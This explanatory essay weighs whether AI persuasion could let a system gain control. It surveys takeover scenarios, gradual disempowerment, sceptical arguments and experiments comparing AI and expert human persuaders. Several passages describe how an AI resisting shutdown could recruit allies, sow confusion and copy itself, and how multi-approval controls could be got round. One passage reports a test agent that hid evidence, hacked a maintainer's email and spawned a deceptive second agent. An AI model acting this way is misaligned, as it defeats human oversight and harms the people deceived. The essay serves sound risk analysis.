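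Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course as the July episode. In Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the main differences were that the July agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The July episode therefore mostly involved hacking. Christiano said a system that did see people as obstacles would prefer them to be distracted, or fewer of them to be paying attention, and everything they rely on to have been hacked or manipulated. It might take over one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, in what El Diario de Sonora calls a snowball effect.

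The second lecture was about how an AI system could respond to people who tried to stop it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying the system could "recruit human allies or to play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, the system could also create confusion, so that ordinary people wouldn't know whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or technology company was abusing AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the lecture covered manipulation campaigns alongside cyberattacks, new weapons and the seizure of robots.

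Christiano gave one example of an AI agent that had already treated a person as an obstacle. Field reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and came up against the human who maintained the project. The agent hid the evidence of what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable.

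Christiano's probabilities are for a takeover by any means. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. In September, he had put catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He says any such number is a subjective opinion.

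### Why ordinary skill could be enough

Christiano doesn't claim that an AI system could do all this with ordinary persuasive skill. He told Patel there was a reasonable chance that developers would produce systems much better than humans at almost everything within a year, and that presumably includes persuasion. But people with ordinary persuasive skill already recruit allies, set groups against each other and hide who is behind an event.

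In May 2016 two Facebook pages called opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, on the same day. People from both sides turned up and shouted at each other across the street. The following year the US Senate Intelligence Committee disclosed that Russian operatives had been running both pages, and that the whole thing had cost them about $200. Nobody who came had to change their mind about anything. The operatives supplied a time and a place, and the protesters supplied the hostility. (They also went home afterwards, and Texas remained under the control of Texans.)

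Recruiting allies can be just as easy if the system chooses people whose interests already overlap with its own. Suppose that a government suspects an AI system of having escaped control and orders several data centres to shut down. The company that owns them would lose a lot of money and would like to hear that the evidence is weak, while opposition politicians would like to hear that the government wants the technology for itself. The system can send each of them genuine documents that support what they already suspect, and most of them may never learn that they are helping it. It only needs to delay the shutdown until it has copied itself somewhere else, so it doesn't have to convince anyone that AI should be in charge.

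Confusion is also easier to produce than belief. A system could bring down a government with a false story only if a great many people accepted it, but it could make people hesitate with a story that seemed about as likely as the truth. Here the truth would be that a computer program is trying to take over, and many people would find it more natural to blame a politician.

These tactics have limits that more skill might remove. Officials who can't tell who is acting may decide to switch off everything they can reach. Allies who join out of self-interest leave when their interests change, and a company that defends its product against a regulator has no reason to continue once the product has taken over the company. The system must also have some use for the time it gains, so ordinary skill at manipulation is enough only if it already has other means of gaining power. If it can't copy itself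 or control any machinery, the confusion gains it a week, and then somebody switches it off.

The escalation could also stop for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the commentator thezvi (2026) accepts much of Christiano's case but thinks many people doubt that an incident like the one in July could grow into something irreversible. A system that had secured its high scores might have no further goal, or might stop because of the risks, or people might notice in time. Christiano's scenario requires the system to keep going after it has achieved what it was trained to pursue. Christiano might answer that it would have to keep going to protect its scores from the people who would correct them, but this is the familiar argument about subgoals, and the system's skill at persuasion doesn't settle it.

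### Control that people hand over

Hinton co-wrote a broader account than the one he gives in interviews. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, says that AI is advancing in hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. It warns that AI systems with undesirable goals could gain people's trust, acquire resources and influence important decision-makers. They might also copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid interference, and use weapons in an open conflict. The paper adds that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people freely hand it over, as companies, governments and armies may do for efficiency.

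Manipulation contributes to the first half of that account but isn't necessary in the second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the same range among those who expect humanity to lose control, from a sudden takeover to people ceding control bit by bit.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest treatment of the gradual version. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and complain, but also because states and companies need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may have to resign. If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and eventually replace soldiers, states and companies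 will have less reason to care what people want.

Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A bank might let an AI system decide on loans because the system makes fewer bad ones. Other banks would then have to follow or lose money. Ten years later, hardly anyone at these banks could judge a loan, and the regulator would use AI to check the decisions because there would be too many for people to read. No system would have lied to anybody, and the loans might well be better. But customers who wanted human judgement back would have to win a political fight against companies and a state that now depended on AI lending for their income.

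Kulveit and colleagues argue that the damage spreads from one part of society to another. Companies that need few workers can spend their money on influencing the state, the state writes the rules for companies, and a culture increasingly made by AI affects what people think to ask of either. People who tried to protect their jobs by voting might find that their votes had lost influence too.

One objection is that people would still own the banks and elect the government, and so could stop the process whenever they liked. The paper answers that anyone who stopped alone would lose out to competitors, and that collective action relies on the same institutions that humans are losing control of. This seems right about a single bank, but less obviously right about a large state, which can bind all its banks at once. Also, if a few owners kept directing the AI systems that had displaced everyone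 else, the result would be an oligarchy. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the owners would have to stop directing the systems too, perhaps because those who overruled their systems kept losing money to those who didn't.

The gradual version doesn't require an AI system to have conflicting goals, seek control or be good at talking. Manipulation could speed it up, for instance if a system that advised the bank exaggerated its own reliability. But the bank's managers would have enough reason to hand over the loans even if all the advice were true.

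The table lists manipulation as sufficient if, in a given account, a system could gain control by manipulation alone, as contributory if the system also uses other means, and as unnecessary if control could pass to AI without manipulation.

| Author | Role of manipulation | Level of skill assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, in his most sweeping remarks | Sufficient | Better than any person |
| Bostrom | Contributory; one way out of the box, with hacking as an alternative | Far beyond human |
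| Carlsmith | Contributory | Above the best humans at some powerful tasks, which need not include persuasion |
| Karnofsky | Contributory | About human, in very many copies |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Contributory; unnecessary if people hand over authority | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Contributory in the Sable story; unnecessary to the general argument | Above the best human, though the story mostly uses ordinary methods |
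| Christiano | Contributory | Probably superhuman, though ordinary skill could serve for the tactics he describes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unnecessary | None |

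## The case that persuasion is too weak to give control

Every author in that table except Kulveit and his colleagues expects persuasion to contribute at least something to a takeover. Sceptics think it would contribute very little. They argue that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, that people are harder to fool than we tend to assume, that clever people overestimate how much power cleverness brings, and that institutions rarely let one person give away anything important. These arguments don't depend on one another.

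### A ceiling on persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is a limit to how persuasive AI can become. They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did. They accept that AI far surpasses humans at chess but think few real tasks resemble chess. In many others, the outcome depends partly on chance, so even a perfect performer would make some "irreducible error", and they think humans already do about as well as anyone could. For example, a caretaker may refuse to open a door because his manager told him off that morning, which a stranger could not foresee, however skilled.

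They name forecasting and persuasion as two such tasks. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Those last words exclude most of the experiments cited against them. In one set of tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants talked to a language model and then only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate without a chatbot's encouragement.

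A test that could refute the prediction would need targets who have something real to lose by complying, and trained humans to compare the AI with. Suppose a company lets researchers try to get passwords out of 400 employees, all of whom know they could lose their jobs for sharing one. A team of professional social engineers approaches 200 of them, chosen at random, and an AI system approaches the other 200. If the professionals get 20 passwords and the system gets 22, the result is consistent with the prediction. If the system gets 60 instead, the prediction is wrong, at least for passwords.

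Even then, the result would be open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. If the system got its 60 passwords by writing politely every day for a month, long after the professionals had lost interest, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it was more patient rather than more persuasive, though the company would have lost the passwords either way. The definition of a simple tool is also unclear. If the professionals could use a language model themselves, AI would be competing partly against AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, objects in a similar way to their broader claim that AI isn't more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. By that definition, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people. The essay points out that teams of a human and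 a chess program were once thought stronger than the program alone, but around 2013 the human stopped contributing anything.

The same essay says the prediction about persuasion is already failing, but the debate experiment it cites, apparently the one by Salvi and colleagues, asked people only for their opinions. The essay also mentions people who harmed themselves, or tried to harm others, after long conversations with chatbots. Those people did act against their own interests, but these cases don't show whether a trained human would have had less influence over them.

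*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a more general reply from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance very fast. It agrees that persuasion must have a limit somewhere, but sees no reason to put it at the human level. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, it notes, which is far below the speed of light. Someone who had never left their native village couldn't have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Estimates of such limits also have a poor record. In 1980 an observer might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and teams of those amateurs did better still.

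This makes it unlikely that humans are exactly at the limit. But a limit slightly above us would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument almost as well, since they deny only that AI will do *meaningfully* better, and the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room for improvement. The AI Futures Project's examples of persuaders also don't quite fit the prediction. Steve Jobs mostly sold people things they wanted, and in 1985 he couldn't get Apple's board to side with him against John Sculley, the chief executive he had talked into leaving Pepsi.

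Even if the prediction is right, there is still a good deal to worry about. Trained humans already get people to act against their own interests, as fraudsters do. A system no more persuasive than a good fraudster would fall short of what Hinton expects, but it would be persuasive enough for Karnofsky's scenario, which involves hundreds of millions of copies.

### How people resist persuasion

The AI Futures Project also argues that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to become perfect forecasters. This argument is weaker for persuasion, because our ancestors benefited from getting better at persuading one another and at resisting persuasion.

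In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people must be reasonably good at deciding whom to believe. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile, yet people still listen to one another. He argues that they consider whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and whether the speaker stands to gain. Mercier thinks people more often go wrong by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

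He also thinks many strange beliefs spread because holding them does the believer no harm. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring, and one man went there with a rifle. Other believers thought children were in danger but did very little about it, with some leaving the restaurant a one-star review.

A person can also resist an argument without being able to answer it. In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski imagines visitors in robes and beads who come to your door to warn you about a UFO. After an hour their case seems ironclad, but you can still notice the robes and shut the door. He meant this as advice about people who worry over superintelligence, but it would also apply to dealing with one. An engineer who had decided beforehand that no argument would get her password could refuse to hand it over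 without finding the flaw in the AI's argument.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that some people who say they can fly are right, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of earlier cranks would have lost their money. Refusing to listen means missing the surprising claims that are true. That loss is tolerable when the claims come from strangers, but much less so when they come from a system whose job is to tell you things you don't know.

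Political campaigns provide the best evidence that people resist persuasion outside the laboratory. In a field experiment on campaigning, researchers choose at random which voters a campaign will contact, then compare those voters' choice of candidate with that of the others. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments and estimated an average effect of zero. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero. Campaigns employ experienced people, spend large sums and want only a vote, which takes the voter little effort, so these results are evidence against the view that talk is powerful.

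Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions, which PoliSciData summarises. Persuasion worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Persuasion long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect tended to fade. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's influence on the 2024 elections, gives further reasons to doubt the power of mass persuasion. The people a campaign wants to persuade are hard to reach, tailoring messages to them with AI has had limited effect, and their social and personal circumstances matter more than any AI-generated content.

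But an average effect of zero can hide a few people who are easy to persuade. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how Working America, an organisation linked to the trade unions, looked for them. It ran experiments early in the campaign to see which groups of voters could be persuaded, and follow-up studies found that the same groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting these groups gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. An AI system could run many more experiments than a campaign can, though each one would add to the risk that somebody reported the system.

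Voters in a general election are also unusually hard to move. Most have known for years which party they prefer, and they hear from the other side too. By contrast, an engineer who asks an AI system why a server keeps crashing usually has no opinion to defend, and nobody is arguing for a different explanation. She has good reason to believe the system by Mercier's own tests, because its answer fits what she knows, it has given her right answers many times before, and it has no apparent motive to mislead her. Vigilance therefore seems likely to protect people against a stranger who wants a password, but much less likely to protect them against an assistant they have relied on for two years.

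### Einstein's cat

Ceglowski agrees with Hinton that an AI system on a server would have to talk to people to get what it wants, but he doesn't think it would get very far. In his talk, he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied feline motivation for the rest of his career and still not have been able to talk an unwilling cat into it. Einstein was physically strong, so he could have tried force, but Ceglowski thinks the cat could have resisted fairly well, and force has nothing to do with intelligence.

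Ceglowski finds the same lesson in Australia's war on the emus. In the 1930s the army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus for struggling farmers, but the birds scattered and the army failed. His account ends there, but the government then went back to paying bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The cleverer side can lose badly with one method and then try another.

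Ceglowski's cat example is also weaker than it looks. Cats don't understand English, so Hawking couldn't use his formidable skill with language on one. Ceglowski suggests that an AI system might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. That was a reasonable doubt in 2016, but developers have since trained systems on an enormous amount of human writing, and many people enjoy talking with them. Cats also often get their way without being in charge. Their owners still decide where they live, what they eat and whether they have kittens, and manage to get most of them to the vet.

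Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, makes the related point that the most intelligent people do not rule. Part of his point is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which bears on whether an AI system would seek control at all. Ceglowski gives the example of a brilliant roommate who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. LeCun's other point is that intelligence isn't enough to gain power. Physics departments, for example, are full of very intelligent people who have no unusual power.

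Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that modern humans have more of it than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains. In their account, a capable AI system would escape control in two steps, first gaining power and then using it against people. Most people who fear superintelligence think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

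The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also argued that it is a mistake to conflate intelligence with power, because the world's most powerful people aren't its smartest. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* answers that powerful people hire physicists, so intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. The essay adds that people also need courage and goals to gain power, whereas a computer doesn't need courage and will be given goals by default. But a president hires physicists with a government's budget, and an AI system wouldn't start with one.

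Rulers depend on their advisers, and a clever adviser can sometimes talk a ruler out of dismissing him. In November 1630 the mother of Louis XIII of France demanded that he dismiss his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, and the court believed that she had succeeded. Richelieu went to see the king and kept his job, and the king's mother ended up in exile. Richelieu stayed in office until he died twelve years later. But he had already served the king for six years before the dispute, and Louis had his own reasons for wanting to be free of his mother. Persuasion preserved a position that Richelieu had gained largely by being useful, and AI systems are becoming useful very quickly.

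### Institutions

Most organisations make decisions more slowly than Louis XIII, who could decide in an afternoon without anyone else's approval. A large bank transfer may need approval from several people and leaves a record that an auditor can read months later. A government's decision to give an AI system control of something important would probably also face objections from newspapers, opposition parties and rival companies, some of which would have their own AI systems to help them argue.

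Narayanan and Kapoor count such controls as layers of protection against a misaligned system, but they don't want a person to approve everything it does. They think that person would either start approving actions without checking them or slow the company so much that a less careful competitor would win. They prefer to give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password. Companies train their staff to spot such messages, but they also rely on filters that catch the messages and browsers that block the fake websites. The persuasiveness of the messages matters less as the filters catch more of them.

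The obvious reply is that an AI system can approach many people at once and needs only some of them to agree. Requiring several approvals makes this much harder. Suppose that a system has a 5% chance of persuading any one official, and that an institution acts only if three officials agree independently. The chance of persuading all three is

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. By the same calculation as for the strangers who might mix the vials, the chance of succeeding with at least one institution is about 12% if the system tries a thousand, and 71% if it tries ten thousand. If one official's approval had been enough, the system would have reached 71% with about 25 institutions. Rules that require several people to agree are therefore very effective, provided that the officials judge independently. If all three rely on the same misleading summary, and any summary that convinces one of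 them convinces the others, the chance returns to 5%. The summary is also just the sort of thing that busy officials ask an AI system to write.

Approaching ten thousand institutions doesn't help, however, if only a few have what the system needs. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies, the government and the military matter most. A system that has to persuade one of these can't make up for poor odds by trying elsewhere. The Project is less reassured by this, because it expects these institutions to adopt AI quickly, and the companies that build it are lightly regulated and very good at using it.

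People can also adopt AI without asking their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that this mostly bypassed the hospitals. It also objects to the idea that organisations will withdraw systems that misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would be shut down immediately and redesigned. But in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

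The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that ordinary security assumes a fairly weak enemy, one that can't devote a state's resources to a single target or change the laws that protect the target. Intelligence agencies face stronger enemies, so they also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the other side. By analogy, an institution should want an AI system that doesn't want to get round its controls. This is sensible, but it assumes that the system is already as formidable as a hostile state. The sceptics question whether talking could ever make it that formidable.

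### If AI out-argues the experts

Hackenburg and others reported in 2026 that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters. If further experiments put this result beyond doubt, it would most weaken the argument that persuasion has a ceiling. It wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests, not just winning their agreement. But they base that prediction on the idea that humans are already near the limit of persuasion. If this turned out to be false for changing people's opinions, it would be harder to believe for getting them to give up their passwords.

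A more persuasive system would weaken Mercier's argument less, because he says that people resist messages that conflict with their interests, whoever sends them. By his reasoning, if a canvasser persuades nobody, a system ten times as persuasive would also persuade nobody. The system would be dangerous mainly to people who have no settled view or who have good reason to trust it.

The cat example is meant to show that a superior mind can't talk an inferior one into anything, so it would fail if an AI system could persuade people. But power would still require more than intelligence. An AI system that won every debate would have no money, office or machinery until somebody gave it these things or it found another way to take them.

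The argument from institutions would hold up best because it doesn't require anyone to be hard to persuade. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan takes a similar approach to the danger that a system might copy itself to other computers. He says we should assume that every model can escape, partly to be conservative, because safety "shouldn't rely on that being difficult". Banks have long assumed that any one employee could be bribed. An organisation could likewise assume that an AI system can talk any one employee into anything, and make sure that no single employee can give it control.

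Such an organisation would still have to keep its rules in place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that removing human bottlenecks and letting AI complete whole tasks will be "an ever-present temptation", though they think the risk of costly errors will restrain it. A system could try to get the second and third approvals removed without deceiving the officials who give them, by showing their manager accurate figures for how much money the delays cost last year.

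## Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders

Hinton expects AI to become better than any person at persuasion, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained humans to keep up, at least when the target has something to lose. The experiments so far mostly test easier tasks, such as changing someone's opinion of a policy or getting a small donation, but they compare AI directly with people, including some very good persuaders. In the largest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

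Hackenburg and colleagues recount that an early AI system could not match the professional debaters it faced, and that a pooled analysis in 2023 found AI no more persuasive than human communicators. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic researchers tested several generations of language models in 2024 and found each more persuasive than the last.

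The same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that belief in the theories fell by about 21% and that the effect was still there two months later. This surprised many people who thought argument couldn't change such beliefs. But the experiment had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a patient person with the same facts would have done as well.

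### Contests with ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans online and ran 600 debates of about ten minutes each, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, learned which side to argue, debated either another participant or GPT-4, and then rated their agreement again. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

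This was a hard test for the persuader, because participants spent the whole debate arguing for the other side. In most conditions they ended up slightly more attached to the side they had been told to defend. The exception was GPT-4 with personal information. Compared with a debate between two people who knew nothing about each other, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%. Leaving out ties, an odds ratio of 1.81 means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in

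1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

of comparisons. Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size.

The human debaters in that experiment earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone, but Liu and colleagues paid their human persuaders for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions for money while a persuader in a chat window argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% right, compared with 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The model was therefore about twice as effective at misleading people as the paid humans were. It was also slightly better at steering them to the right answer.

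A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders, although it was also better than them at persuading people of wrong answers. At the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice about 60% of the time, down from 73% before. Quiz takers followed human persuaders' advice almost as often after such a failure as before it.

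Mercier would probably not be surprised that people learned to distrust a source that often misled them. But the experiment lasted only ten questions, and a system that was right nine times out of ten would give its users far fewer errors to notice.

### What personal information adds

Hinton has said that AI is better at manipulating someone whose Facebook page it can see. Salvi and colleagues' original paper seemed to support him by reporting that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected comparison just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). The best estimate is that personal information raised the odds of agreement by 49%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase.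 GPT-4 with personal information still beat ordinary people, but the experiment can't establish that the information was the reason. Human debaters given the same information did no better with it, perhaps because they had no extra time to read it.

Other research is divided on whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to a reader's personality, politics or moral values, in marketing, politics and health. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a political experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better on average than one well-written message for everybody.

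*The Levers of Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides the firmest evidence because of its size. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the simplest, they told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the statement under discussion and why. In the others, they trained the system on this kind of information and details such as age and party. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never more than 1.

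One possible reason is that people in a conversation supply the most useful information themselves, by saying why they disagree. A chatbot can respond to those reasons, while the writer of a tailored advertisement has to guess them. But none of these experiments gave the AI anything like what a personal assistant might learn from two years of someone's emails, so they can't rule out that such information would help much more.

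### Training, instructions and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared AI systems with one another across 707 issues to find out what makes some more persuasive. It had no human persuaders either. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. With GPT-4o, they had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the effect was 52% larger.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points of attitude change. An earlier experiment with 24 models and nearly 26,000 Americans found that the gains in persuasion from single political messages shrank as models grew (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*). By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably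 the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the initial stage of learning from text.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least a dozen possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hinton's account requires a system that compares possible messages by their likely results, and this procedure is a working example, although here people built it deliberately.

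The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. The researchers gave them eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions, listens without judging and shares personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

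On average, 81% of the models' factual claims were more accurate than not, but this share fell as persuasiveness rose. When instructed to use information, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the shift was 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

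The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The models' false claims seem to arise because a model that tries to produce 25 relevant facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The 2026 study compared AI with expert human persuaders. Its first version, from June, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, but the November revision limits the claim to text-based dialogue. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner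 was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues worked hard to find good human persuaders and motivate them. They began with 132 ordinary online workers. To find people with a natural talent for persuasion, they also ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors and invited the best to take part in the study. Then they recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

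The debaters voted on which proposals to use, so everyone argued about the topics the debaters thought they could argue best. The four most persuasive debaters won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, and the tournament winners and the canvassers competed for prizes of the same size. The debaters also received a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. These bonuses came to about £159 per debater. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

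The table gives the shift each group produced relative to the control group, in points on a 100-point scale, and how many points further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
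| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, and the best human group achieved about 70% of that effect. The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans on all ten topics. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Group averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater who had received coaching, moved people by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI.

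For typed arguments about policy, these results fairly strongly support Hinton's second premise, that a sufficiently intelligent system would be better than any person. The systems that outperformed people were not superintelligent, and some were already more than a year old.

The coaching was an attempt to help the humans catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters chatted with the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point in its place. They came back writing messages about a fifth longer, but they were only about one point more persuasive than before, a difference that could be chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The first of those figures is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it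 compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, not with its average across three.)

### The AI at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to about 92 seconds per reply and shortened their replies to about 55 words. With these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same AI at full speed.

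The researchers think persuasiveness depends on the number of claims made. At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. As this explanation would predict, people thought the slowed AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it, while their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much.

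This is good evidence that the AI's lead over experts depended on how much it could write, and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims was the cause, because the experiment changed length, speed and claims together. The debaters' figures also don't fully fit that explanation. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about the debaters compensated for making fewer.

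Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If a long list helps people find a good argument, they can reason with it, but if the list merely impresses them, it bypasses their judgement.

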